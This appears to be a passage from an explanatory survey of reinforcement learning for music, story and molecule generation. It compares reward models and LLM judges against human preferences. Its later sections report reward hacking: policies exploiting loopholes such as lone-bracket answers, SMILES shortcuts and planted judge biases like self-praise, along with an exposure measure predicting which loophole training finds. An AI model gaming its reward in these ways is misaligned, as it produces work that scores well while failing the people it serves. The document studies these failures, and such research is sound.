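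The score depends heavily on the sound of the piano. Jonason and colleagues played the same ten pieces with five different sets of piano samples, and the average predicted enjoyment ranged from 5.3 to 6.6. The policy couldn't choose its own piano, and GRPO compares pieces played on the same one, so a constant bonus for a good instrument would cancel out. But training may still have favoured notes and volumes that suit that particular Yamaha.

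Jonason and colleagues also used Audiobox to rate recordings of real pianists. Its predicted enjoyment was 7.60 for a Chopin waltz played by Vladimir Ashkenazy, 6.95 for a Mozart sonata recorded by Ingrid Haebler, and 6.27 for a live performance by Hiromi Uehara. The trained model's pieces often scored higher than real performances, although listeners in the study gave them an average of about 5.3. Those listeners did not rate the pianists, so their scores are not directly comparable with Audiobox's. Jonason and colleagues still took the result as a sign of the reward's limitations rather than the model's skill. Audiobox also rated complete silence slightly higher for production quality (6.74) than the Mozart recording (6.71).

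Jonason and colleagues also trained for 1,000 iterations instead of 200, once with the KL penalty and once without it. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. The researchers measured this by averaging the piano rolls (charts of pitch against time) of 1,000 pieces. The average of varied pieces is a blur, but with more aggressive training it showed clear patterns, which means that many pieces had the same notes in the same places.

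They did not play the results of these longer runs to listeners, so although a higher score came with less variety, it is unclear whether any single piece sounded worse.

### A reward model trained on votes about generated music

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores match people's choices. Their own reward model passes a text prompt and a recording through existing networks, which they left unchanged. They trained only a small network on top, using the Bradley–Terry formula and about 17,500 pairs of clips. Most of the pairs came from paid listeners and votes on Music Arena, a website where people compare generated music. The rest came from professional musicians' ratings, which the researchers turned into pairs wherever two clips' average ratings differed by at least half a point.

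TuneJury's predictions matched people's judgments on 70.9% of 2,035 new pairs. The predictions were more reliable when the two scores were further apart, with 97% correct when the gap was largest and 46% when it was smallest. TuneJury got 91% of the musicians' pairs right, which raised the overall accuracy. It probably did so well on these pairs because Kim and colleagues had already removed the ones that were close.

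On a separate set of 1,340 Music Arena votes, TuneJury agreed with 71.9%, while the five other scorers ranged from 67% to 74%, with Audiobox at 67.4%. On a different set of comparisons, the content enjoyment rating used in SMART matched people's choices only 61% of the time. These tests used many kinds of generated music, so Audiobox might do better or worse on solo piano.

TuneJury did much worse on music from newer generators. It agreed with 53.7% of votes from February and March 2026, after its training data ended, but recovered to 64.0% in April. Part of the error came from consistently scoring some generators too high or too low. A fixed correction for each generator, estimated from about 100 new votes, improved agreement by about five points for February and March, but the same corrections did not help in April.

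Reinforcement learning turns the policy into a new generator, so a reward model that was accurate for the policy's first outputs may be unreliable for its later ones. The researchers would need new votes from listeners to find out.

Some of TuneJury's scores also show how a policy might exploit it. A steady electronic tone at 1,760 hertz scored −0.07, slightly above the average of −0.18 for 20 clips of real music. White noise scored around −4, so TuneJury gives low scores to some sounds that aren't music, but evidently not all. Its rankings also changed with the instrument sounds. When Kim and colleagues played 300 MIDI files with a different set of samples, only a third of the files in the top tenth stayed there. A change in ranking is worse for GRPO than a shift in the average, because it changes which pieces the update reinforces.

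Kim and colleagues used TuneJury as a training reward. Instead of GRPO, they chose *expert iteration*, which is closer to filtering. A small audio generator made 900 clips for 100 prompts, TuneJury picked the best 90, and the generator trained on those. The table shows the average score and the embedding distance from a reference collection of 706 real recordings. A lower distance means that the clips as a whole are more like the real recordings.

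| Training | TuneJury score | Distance from real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 | 1.76 |
| One round, small updates | −0.10 | 2.05 |
| One round, medium updates | +0.11 | 2.04 |
| One round, large updates | +0.15 | 2.43 |
| Two rounds, small updates | −0.22 | 2.59 |
| Three rounds, small updates | −0.43 | 2.74 |

One round of training raised the score but moved the music further from the real recordings. The score fell with more rounds, and after three it was lower than before training. Kim and colleagues think it fell because each round began with a generator whose output the previous round had already narrowed. The test used the same 100 prompts as the training, so the gains may be smaller on new prompts.

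Kim and colleagues argue that the trade-off in the single-round results is evidence that TuneJury captures a real preference, since training on random scores would not produce it. This is weak evidence, because a reward for loudness could also rise steadily while the music moved away from real recordings. Asking people whether they preferred the trained generator's clips would be a better test, but Kim and colleagues report no such listening study.

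Filtering can raise the score without any training. With MusicGen-large, a different generator, picking the best of 32 clips for each prompt increased the average from 0.39 to 1.37.

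## Rewarding stories with a learned judge of quality

Researchers can test a judge of stories by checking how often it agrees with readers' past choices. They can also have it pick the best of several stories by one model and ask people whether it picked well. The hardest test is to use the judge as a reward and see whether people prefer what the trained model writes. This is harder because training pushes the model toward whatever text scores highly, including text unlike anything readers have compared. A judge that does well on one test may still fail another. For TuneJury, only the agreement with past choices is known.

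### Learning from human-written stories

Early experiments used learned judges because the available automatic scores worked badly as rewards. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write a story about five photos from an album, with about one sentence per photo. People had written several stories for each album, so a program could score a new story by the words and phrases it shared with theirs.

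Using METEOR, one of these overlap scores, as the reward raised the average METEOR score from 34.8 to 40.2, but the stories turned into strings of common words such as "They were to be a of the." ROUGE produced similar nonsense. Two people can describe the same photos in quite different words, so many sensible stories scored close to zero on BLEU and CIDEr, and training on either brought no consistent improvement.

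Wang and colleagues then learned a reward from the human stories themselves. Their method, AREL, trains two networks in alternation. The reward model $R_\theta$ learns to widen the gap between the average score of human stories and that of the policy's stories:

$$\mathbb{E}_{W \sim \text{human}}[R_\theta(W)] - \mathbb{E}_{W \sim \pi}[R_\theta(W)].$$

The policy then trains with REINFORCE on $R_\theta(W) - \log \pi(W)$. The second term is an entropy bonus like the one in the KL version of the melody objective, but AREL has no reference model. If the policy finds a meaningless phrase that scores well, the reward model is soon trained to give stories containing it lower scores. A fixed score such as METEOR can't adapt in this way. But the reward still measures only how much a story resembles human writing, so a dull story that a person might have written can score well.

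For each of 150 albums, five Mechanical Turk workers saw a human story and a generated one and guessed which was human. They mistook AREL's story for the human one 38.4% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the network before reinforcement learning and 13.8% for the network trained on CIDEr. When workers compared AREL with the network it had started from, they chose AREL's story as more expressive 66.1% of the time and the other story 18.8% of the time. AREL's METEOR score had barely moved from 34.8, so the overlap scores were poor tests of a story as well as poor rewards.

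AREL's results probably owe more to learning from human examples than to its particular formula. Stories from a standard adversarial network, which also learns to tell human stories from generated ones, fooled the workers 34.3% of the time.

### Human choices against a sentiment classifier

A ready-made classifier is a cheaper source of reward than new human judgments, and Ziegler and colleagues compared the two directly. They trained GPT-2 to continue short passages from books by about a sentence, in a "positive and happy" way. One version took its reward from a classifier that had learned to separate positive from negative Amazon product reviews. The other used a reward model that had learned from 5,000 human choices. For each choice, a person read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. The reward model extended the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

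$$P(b \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

Three raters voted on each of 1,024 new passages, and the model trained on human choices won 77% to 23%. It beat the original GPT-2 by 88% to 12%.

Both versions used the same kind of training, so the gap probably comes mostly from the rewards. A classifier's score measures what its training labels recorded, which here was whether a customer liked a product. That has little to do with whether a scene takes a cheerful turn. The goal-verb rewards for plots had a similar problem when they counted adoring a party as a romance. In both cases the program could work as designed and still reward the wrong thing.

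The result doesn't show that classifiers are always worse, because this one had learned from a different kind of text and a different question. A classifier trained on happy and unhappy fiction might have closed much of the gap. The test also favoured the other model, because the raters came from the company that had supplied the choices that model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such a test measures how well a model fits its raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what people care about.

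The 5,000 choices were enough even though they were noisy. The researchers agreed with the hired raters on the best of four continuations only 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. A version trained on 20,000 choices did only slightly better, at 52% to 48%. But the tone of one sentence is easy to judge, and a judge of whole stories has to recognise much more. In one published example, the trained model continued a scene at a police station in three ways, and somebody smiles in all three.

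### Scores from a larger language model

An LLM judge can give opinions on whole stories without any new human labels. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, used one to train small "student" models. Each student continued the same fairy-tale opening with a story of up to 90 tokens. The "teacher", Llama 3.1 8B, then gave it 0 to 3 points each for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward also included a bonus for length, and a KL penalty applied on top of it:

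$$R = \frac{S/9 + 0.4 \times L/100}{1.4}.$$

Here $S$ is the teacher's total score out of 9, and $L$ is the number of words. One more point from the teacher adds about 0.08, and so do 28 more words.

For one student, the best story of the whole run had 82 words and scores of 1, 2 and 3, so its reward was

$$\frac{6/9 + 0.4 \times 0.82}{1.4} \approx 0.71.$$

The story scored the 3 for creativity and includes the sentence "She introduced her red coat into the eyes of his safety." A randomly chosen story from late in another student's training scored 1, 0 and 0. It still received a reward of 0.27, including 0.19 for its length of 67 words.

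Before reinforcement learning, the six students had trained on different amounts of text, from 20 million to 900 million words. The student with the least training learned to write longer stories, but the teacher still scored them near zero. The other students' stories became longer and scored higher. The student trained on 90 million words reached an average of 2.3 points out of 9, more than the 500-million-word student had scored before reinforcement learning. Mayer Martins and colleagues concluded that a million words of reinforcement learning could improve storytelling as much as another 410 million words of ordinary text.

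The comparison understates how much text and computing time the method needed. The million words were only the repeated opening lines that the student was given, and it also generated about 20 million words. Reinforcement learning took 20 hours on a graphics processor, while training on 900 million words took less than 10.

The larger problem is that the same teacher supplied the reward and measured the improvement. No people rated the stories, so the result shows that training can raise this teacher's scores, but not that the stories got better. The most useful outside evidence comes from a test of tracking objects through a described series of changes, on which the 900-million-word student's score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. This gain is consistent with better coherence, but it is small and comes from one training run.

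### A judge that writes an analysis first

*Rewarding Creativity* combined expert opinions with the judging ability of a language model. Its judge reads the character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, followed by two possible continuations. It writes an analysis of both and then names the better one.

The researchers began with more than 4,000 pairs of stories for which professional screenwriters had chosen a winner without giving reasons. To get reasons, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair twice, once with the stories in each order, because language models often favour a story for its position. They kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs remained, roughly a third, compared with the quarter expected if each verdict had been a coin toss.

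The judge first learned to imitate these analyses. The researchers then trained it using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This stage used the remaining human pairs, plus others on which several language models had agreed in both orders. On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the 32-billion-parameter judge was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size was right 54.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

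A judge that compares two stories doesn't produce a score for one, but GRPO needs a reward for every story in a group. The researchers solved this by picking one story in each group at random as the reference, $y_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the judge picks } y_i \text{ over } y_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{if the judge picks } y_{\text{ref}} \text{ over } y_i \\ 0 & \text{if } y_i \text{ is the reference.} \end{cases}$$

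Suppose a group has eight stories and the reference is the third best. Two stories get +1, the reference gets 0, and five get −1, so the average is −0.375. Subtracting the average leaves the two best stories with 1.375 each, the reference with 0.375, and the other five with −0.625 each. The update therefore reinforces the top three. It doesn't distinguish the fourth-best story from the worst, although a different reference in another group might separate them.

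An advantage of this design is that the judge doesn't need to score stories on an absolute scale. However, it always compares two stories by the same policy, which may be more alike, and so harder to tell apart, than the pairs in the accuracy test.

The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on a large amount of fiction. After reinforcement learning, human annotators compared its stories with others written for the same 300 new prompts:

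| Compared with | Trained model preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained on the Bradley–Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

People read the stories and preferred them by a wide margin, which is much stronger evidence than a rise in the judge's own scores. In the second comparison, the full method changed the reward and also gave extra weight to some training examples. When the researchers changed only the reward, the version with the new judge still won 62.7% of the time.

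It is less clear that the written analysis made the difference. The Bradley–Terry model had learned almost nothing about the screenwriters' preferences, so the experiment mainly shows that an informative reward works better than a nearly uninformative one. Training also included more imitation of excerpts from published novels, which may explain some of the improvement over the starting model. The researchers report only overall preferences, so readers might have liked the new stories for their plots, their style or their closer fit to the outline.

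### Rewarding a plan that helps predict the next chapter

Published novels can also provide a reward without anyone judging a generated story. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trains a model to plan the next chapter of a book. The model reads a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a more detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model writes the chapter from that plan.

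The reward depends on how much the plan helps the frozen model predict the chapter that the novelist really wrote. The measure is perplexity, which for a chapter $y$ of $T$ tokens and story information $x$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

Adding the plan $a$ gives a percentage improvement of

$$I = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

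The reward is 0 if a plan lowers perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 for an improvement from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. For example, lowering perplexity from 20 to 19.7 is a 1.5% improvement, so the reward is 0.9.

These percentages are averages per token, so small changes compound over a chapter. Over 3,000 tokens, the drop from 20 to 19.7 makes the whole chapter about $5 \times 10^{19}$ times as probable. Useful plans were rare before training, when the average plan of the seven-billion-parameter model made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict. Gurung and Lapata added the lower reward levels so that the policy would have something to learn from early on.

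This differs from rewarding predictable output, as Jiang and colleagues did when they scored notes by the probability that other networks assigned to them. The reward here doesn't depend on the generated chapter, so the policy can't get a higher reward by making the prose bland. It also can't copy the real chapter into its plan, because it never sees that chapter.

But the reward treats one author's choice as the right answer. A plan for a better chapter than the novelist's could get no reward. A plan might also be rewarded without contributing a good plot idea if it correctly guesses which characters appear or how formal the narration is, since such details affect many tokens. Gurung and Lapata call the method a proxy and state its main assumption, that making the real chapter more predictable should also make the generated chapter better. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*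 (2025), a later paper on the same task, also calls the reward a proxy.

They tested the assumption by having human readers compare pairs of generated chapters. On almost every measure, the readers preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to chapters from untrained models or from a model fine-tuned directly on the books. This is evidence that the reward works for training, although on a narrower task than inventing a story, because the sketch and synopsis already settle most of the plot. The preference was stronger for science fiction and fantasy, but the test set came from only four books, so this may reflect those books more than the genres.

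### How often judges agree with readers

The screenwriters' pairs covered one kind of task. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader test called StoryRMB, which has 1,133 sets of four stories. The four stories in each set are written for the same premise, and a judge has to pick the one the test counts as best, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

In 624 of the sets, four different language models wrote the stories. Four other language models ranked them, and the researchers measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau,

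$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{6},$$

where $N_c$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of story pairs that two rankings put in the same order and in opposite orders. Four stories make six pairs. If the average $\tau$ was below 0.6, as it was for 230 sets, people ranked the stories themselves. For the other 394, people checked the models' combined ranking and left it unchanged when they couldn't decide.

Each of the other 509 sets contains one human story and three machine-written ones. Xia and colleagues started with 600 premises from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and human-written stories based on them. They assumed that the human story was the best in each set and asked annotators only to confirm this. The annotators were unsure about 91 sets, which the researchers dropped, and confirmed the rest.

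| Judge | Type | Sets judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 66.3% |
| Grok 3 | LLM judge | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 24.3% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | Reward model | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | Reward model | 32.7% |
| GRM, 8B | Reward model | 31.1% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Reward model | 31.0% |
| WQRM | Reward model | 24.0% |
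| InternLM2-Reward, 20B | Reward model | 21.3% |
| InternLM2-Reward, 7B | Reward model | 18.7% |
| QRM, 8B | Reward model | 14.9% |
| StoryReward-Llama, 8B | Reward model for stories | 61.4% |
| StoryReward-Qwen, 8B | Reward model for stories | 75.0% |

Three of the general reward models did clearly worse than chance, which can happen only if a judge consistently gives higher scores to stories with some feature that the best ones lack. Xia and colleagues found that existing judges did much worse on the sets with a human story, which suggests that they tend to score machine-written stories higher. This tendency could explain the lowest results, since a judge that never picked the human story and chose at random on all the other sets would be right about 14% of the time, close to QRM's 14.9%.

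An LLM scoring method that the researchers tested separately also showed the gap, picking the right story in 94% of the all-machine sets but only 54% of the sets with a human story. Part of that difference may come from how they built the test. Language models helped choose the winners in the all-machine sets, which should make those winners easier for other language models to predict. In the sets with a human story, the researchers chose the intended winner in advance. If the annotators knew which story it was, as the question they answered suggests, they may have confirmed it too readily.

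Accuracy on StoryRMB is not comparable with accuracy on pairs, because a judge has to place the best story above three others instead of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 60.0% of the screenwriters' pairs and 56.8% of the StoryRMB sets. If the three comparisons in each set were independent, a judge would need to get about 83% of them right to reach 56.8%, so the screenwriters' choices were evidently much harder to predict.

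LitBench, which Fein and colleagues released in 2025, draws on a larger set of opinions. Xia and colleagues describe it as the first standard benchmark for preferences in creative writing, with 43,827 human-labelled pairs collected from Reddit. This is enough data to train a judge as well as test one, though the judge will learn the tastes of Reddit users.

### A reward model trained on stories

Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. About 6,000 pairs came from Douban, a Chinese website, and the researchers treated the more widely read of two similar stories as the better one. About 30,000 pairs matched a human-written story, treated as the better one, with a version that a language model had rewritten, for instance with a different ending. Another 10,000 compared two machine-written continuations, one by a model that had seen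 the human author's continuation and one by a model that had not. Language models labeled the rest, roughly half the total.

The third method replaced a simpler one, in which the researchers used the human continuation as the better example. The reward model trained this way scored below 30% on StoryRMB, probably because it had learned superficial differences between human and machine prose instead of what makes a story good.

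The final version of StoryReward based on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0%, up from 53.5% when Qwen3-8B was used as an LLM judge, and beat every larger model in the test. StoryReward-Llama improved from 24.3% to 61.4%, still below GPT-4o and Grok 3. StoryReward outputs only a score, so its success is another reason to doubt that a judge of fiction has to write an analysis first.

But a program could do fairly well on this test just by recognising human authorship. If it always picked the human story when there was one, and guessed otherwise, it would be right about 59% of the time. Xia and colleagues report that StoryReward was stronger on the sets with a human story and lagged on those with only machine-written stories. A training reward has to tell better machine-written stories from worse ones, because the policy writes every story in the group being compared.

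Real readers' behaviour seems to have contributed little to the gain. When the researchers replaced the Douban pairs with pairs in which the larger of two models had written the better story, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Replacing the rewritten stories lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

### Picking a story and training on the score

Another experiment tested StoryReward only on machine-written stories. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked them. StoryReward and the other reward models then each selected one story from every set of 16. The annotators had ranked StoryReward's selection below the other model's in less than 30% of head-to-head comparisons. So StoryReward can distinguish better stories from worse ones even when one model wrote them all, and a user could apply it as a filter without further training.

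Filtering optimizes against the judge much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Picking the best of 16 stories can make any story at most 16 times as probable, because a story must be among the 16 to win, but training has no such limit. In the experiment by Mayer Martins and colleagues, the KL divergence levelled off at about 6. Since $e^6$ is about 400, the students' stories were typically some 400 times as probable under the trained model as under the original. A fault in the judge that rarely affects the choice among 16 ordinary stories could matter far more after such a large change in probabilities.

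StoryReward may have such a fault. The stories it picked in StoryRMB varied more in sentence length than the correct answers did, by about 12% on Xia and colleagues' measure. They suspect that the model scores uneven sentence lengths higher because human writing often has them. They did not train a story generator with StoryReward, so nobody yet knows whether a policy would learn better storytelling from it or just more variation in sentence length.

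## Why a higher score can mean worse music or writing

If StoryReward does favour uneven sentences, that is a bias in the judge. Scores can also rise while quality falls for other reasons. The reward may omit some aspect of quality, a rule may have a loophole, or the policy may start producing work that the judge cannot score accurately. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

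### Qualities that the reward leaves out

A reward can damage a quality that it doesn't measure. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of plain and varied tunes, and 40% of the plain ones stay within a requested range of pitches but only 20% of the varied ones do. If training for range is so strong that the model writes only tunes that stay within it, the share of plain tunes becomes

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.2} \approx 67\%.$$

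Varied tunes fall from half of the output to a third, although no rule mentions variety. Their share falls because they leave the range more often than the other tunes, and the best policy under a KL penalty changes the relative probability of two outputs only when their rewards differ. A quality that the reward omits is therefore at risk mainly when outputs that have it tend to score lower. This may be why Qwen3-8B wrote so many repeated notes after training on MusicRLVR's checks, since a repeated note can't break a limit on leaps.

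One remedy is to reward the missing quality as well, as SymphonyGen did with instrumental parts, but someone has to notice that it is missing, find a way to measure it and decide how much weight to give it. A KL penalty protects every omitted quality without anyone having to list them, but it does this by keeping the policy close to the starting model, which also preserves that model's faults.

### Loopholes in a rule

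A rule has a loophole when an output can satisfy it in a way the rule's author did not intend. Jaques and colleagues encountered two loopholes in their second experiment, which used Sequence Tutor to design drug-like molecules. The network wrote molecules in SMILES, a notation in which C stands for a carbon atom and N for nitrogen. Only 30.3% of the original network's strings described a valid molecule. The reward covered validity, ease of synthesis, a general score for drug-likeness, and logP, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in an oily liquid compared with water.

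The researchers saw that the model could exploit this reward by repeatedly writing just "N", a valid string for ammonia, or by writing a long run of Cs, which gave an unrealistically high logP. They added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for carbon runs longer than any in that data.

With these penalties in place, the share of valid molecules rose to 35.8% and average logP from 2.07 to 4.21. But drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. The model still generated simpler molecules with more carbon than the original network did. Simple strings are more likely to be valid, and they score well on logP and ease of synthesis. The penalties blocked the two most extreme exploits, but the rest of the reward still favoured the same kind of molecule. The learned probabilities didn't correct this, because the original network already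 gave carbon a high probability.

This kind of penalty covers only exploits that someone has already seen. A validation gate like the one in MusicRLVR can reject a wider class of bad outputs before they appear, but someone still has to anticipate them.

### Predicting which loophole training will find

An audit before training could show which loopholes to close first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using mathematics problems rather than creative work. A small language model answered questions with whole-number solutions, and a second model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:", and the researchers studied 14 patterns of this kind.

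Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*, the number of times per update that they expected it to earn a reward:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times f.$$

Here 256 is the number of answers in each update, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the pattern, and $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A pattern that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted on 60% of problems has an exposure of about 3.1. One that makes up 0.5% of answers and is accepted on 90% of problems has an exposure of about 1.2. By this measure, training should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second on more problems.

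Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers contained one of these patterns, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the policy on examples. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven different judges, and the policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting the pattern that the judge accepted most often would have been right in only 6 of these runs, and predicting the one that the policy wrote most often would have been right in only 2. In six more runs, each with two planted patterns, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit and roughly when.

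The most accurate judge may not be the safest one to train against. In one comparison, a judge that scored 0.979 on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.933 and was exploited in only one. The same may be true of the judge that scores best on StoryRMB.

Blocking a known loophole also did little to delay the next one. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the program reject the pattern that had taken over first in an earlier run. Another pattern took over instead, 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

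All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so when few of them succeed, an exploit that the judge accepts gets a large advantage, about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The same could happen with a musical or literary request that the policy rarely satisfies.

The study used one small policy with planted patterns and no KL penalty, so its success rate may not carry over to other settings. Exposure also did not predict which pattern would dominate later, since in several runs another pattern overtook the first. But the role of exposure is consistent with MusicRLVR, where a shortcut of four identical units spread only when training started from a model that already wrote them often.

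### Biases in a judge

A lone bracket is a complete failure that the judge mistakes for success. A bias is usually less obvious, because it gives extra credit for some irrelevant feature to good and bad outputs alike. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

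where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Suppose a judge adds three points for ornate language, and GRPO trains on four stories. For simplicity, the noise is zero.

| Story | Real quality | Bias | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 | +0.5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.2 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 | +1.2 |
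| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.5 |

Story C is slightly worse than average, but training reinforces it more than twice as strongly as the best story. If its three extra points had been random noise, the next ornate story would be as likely to lose points as to gain them, and the errors would tend to cancel over many updates. A bias toward ornate language keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. The bias also matters more as the policy's stories become more similar in quality. If all four stories had a real quality of 5.5, their scores would differ only because of ornate language.

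Nobody can observe real quality directly, so Wang and colleagues deliberately added biases to the reward. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored answers against a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A second copy checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the score if it was present. The four features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with one bias in each of eight runs. In six runs, the biased score kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

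The biases took hold at very different times. Blessings took hold at step 68 on the health questions, and the chosen words at step 91 there and step 116 on instruction following. The fixed format took 301 steps on instruction following, and self-praise took 460 to 478. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the first 60 steps, when the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Training for real success therefore discouraged self-praise. The chosen words and the blessings were about equally common in both kinds of answer. A bias can thus go unnoticed for hundreds of updates, and a short trial run may never reveal it.

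The training tasks were not creative, but the researchers also tested the models on WritingBench, a collection of varied writing tasks. The table shows these results alongside each model's results on the task it was trained on.

| Reward | Instruction test | WritingBench | Health test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 4.5 | 42.8 | 4.5 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 4.4 | 47.4 | 4.1 |
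| Rubric and chosen words | 27.3 | 3.9 | 44.4 | 4.0 |
| Rubric and self-praise | 23.7 | 3.9 | 36.1 | 3.3 |
| Rubric and fixed format | 27.3 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Rubric and blessings | – | – | 43.2 | 4.0 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving the models worse at their own tasks than before any training. Writing also got worse, though part of the decline after health training also occurred without a planted bias. Natural biases may be weaker than the planted bonus, which was large, since Wang and colleagues counted any answer with a rubric score above 0.5 as a success. The rubric score also came from a language model with its own biases, so it only approximates real quality.

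Developers can often correct for a bias they know about. *Rewarding Creativity* corrected for the order of the stories, and Kim and colleagues corrected, for a while, for differences between music generators. Such corrections don't remove biases that nobody has identified.

### Nonsense that language models rate highly

The clearest evidence of such a bias in literary judgement comes from Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he gave OpenAI's models a plain passage about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then rewrote it many times with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense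 higher than the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. One extreme version that they rated highly included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

Heilig suggests that the preference could pass from one version to the next because companies use models to judge other models' work during development. Several versions share the preference, which fits this explanation, but they might also have learned it from the same human writing. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and he took this as a sign that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. His tests can't confirm either idea, because they measured the models' ratings and not how OpenAI trained them.

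The research had not been peer-reviewed when The Star reported it. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, doubted that people are so different from the models, and Heilig's test as reported had no human raters for comparison. Still, if such a model were used as a reward, a policy that sometimes writes a grand but empty phrase would get a higher reward for it than for a plain sentence that makes sense.

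A judge may also apply different standards to its own writing. *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings* (2026) examined which features of a story predicted the creativity ratings it received from people and from two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. For human stories, the pattern of links between words predicted both people's and models' ratings better than emotional content did. When the models rated their own stories, emotional content mattered more. This is a problem for reinforcement learning if the policy and the judge are copies of the same model.

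### Outputs unlike those the judge learned from

TuneJury became less accurate on music from newer generators, and any reward model can fail in the same way as training changes what the policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues tested a remedy in which people keep judging the policy's latest outputs. They first trained the reward model on human choices between outputs of the original GPT-2, then retrained it 19 times during reinforcement learning.

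For short continuations of fiction, collecting fresh labels made little difference. With 5,000 choices, the model trained on fresh labels and the one trained only on labels for the original outputs each won half of the comparisons for cheerfulness. For vivid description, the split was 52% to 48%. Fresh labels did help with summaries, which used 60,000 choices. The model trained on them won 65% of comparisons for news articles and 64% for Reddit posts, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for the latter. Fresh labels may have made little difference for fiction because making a sentence more cheerful does not take the policy far from its starting point.

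New labels can't correct a fault in the labelling itself. The model trained on fresh labels copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, yet the labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and they think some labellers used copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers found 55 of 60 accurate, compared with 12 of 60 from the original model. But they had wanted a different kind of summary, and because the labels arrived continuously, they didn't notice the problem in time.

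They recommended working in batches instead, training the policy against a fixed reward model, collecting labels on the result, and repeating the process. This gives researchers time to check the labels. The policy may have learned to exploit the labellers' habits, so readers who played no part in the training are better judges for the final evaluation, especially if they can explain their choices.

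### When to stop training

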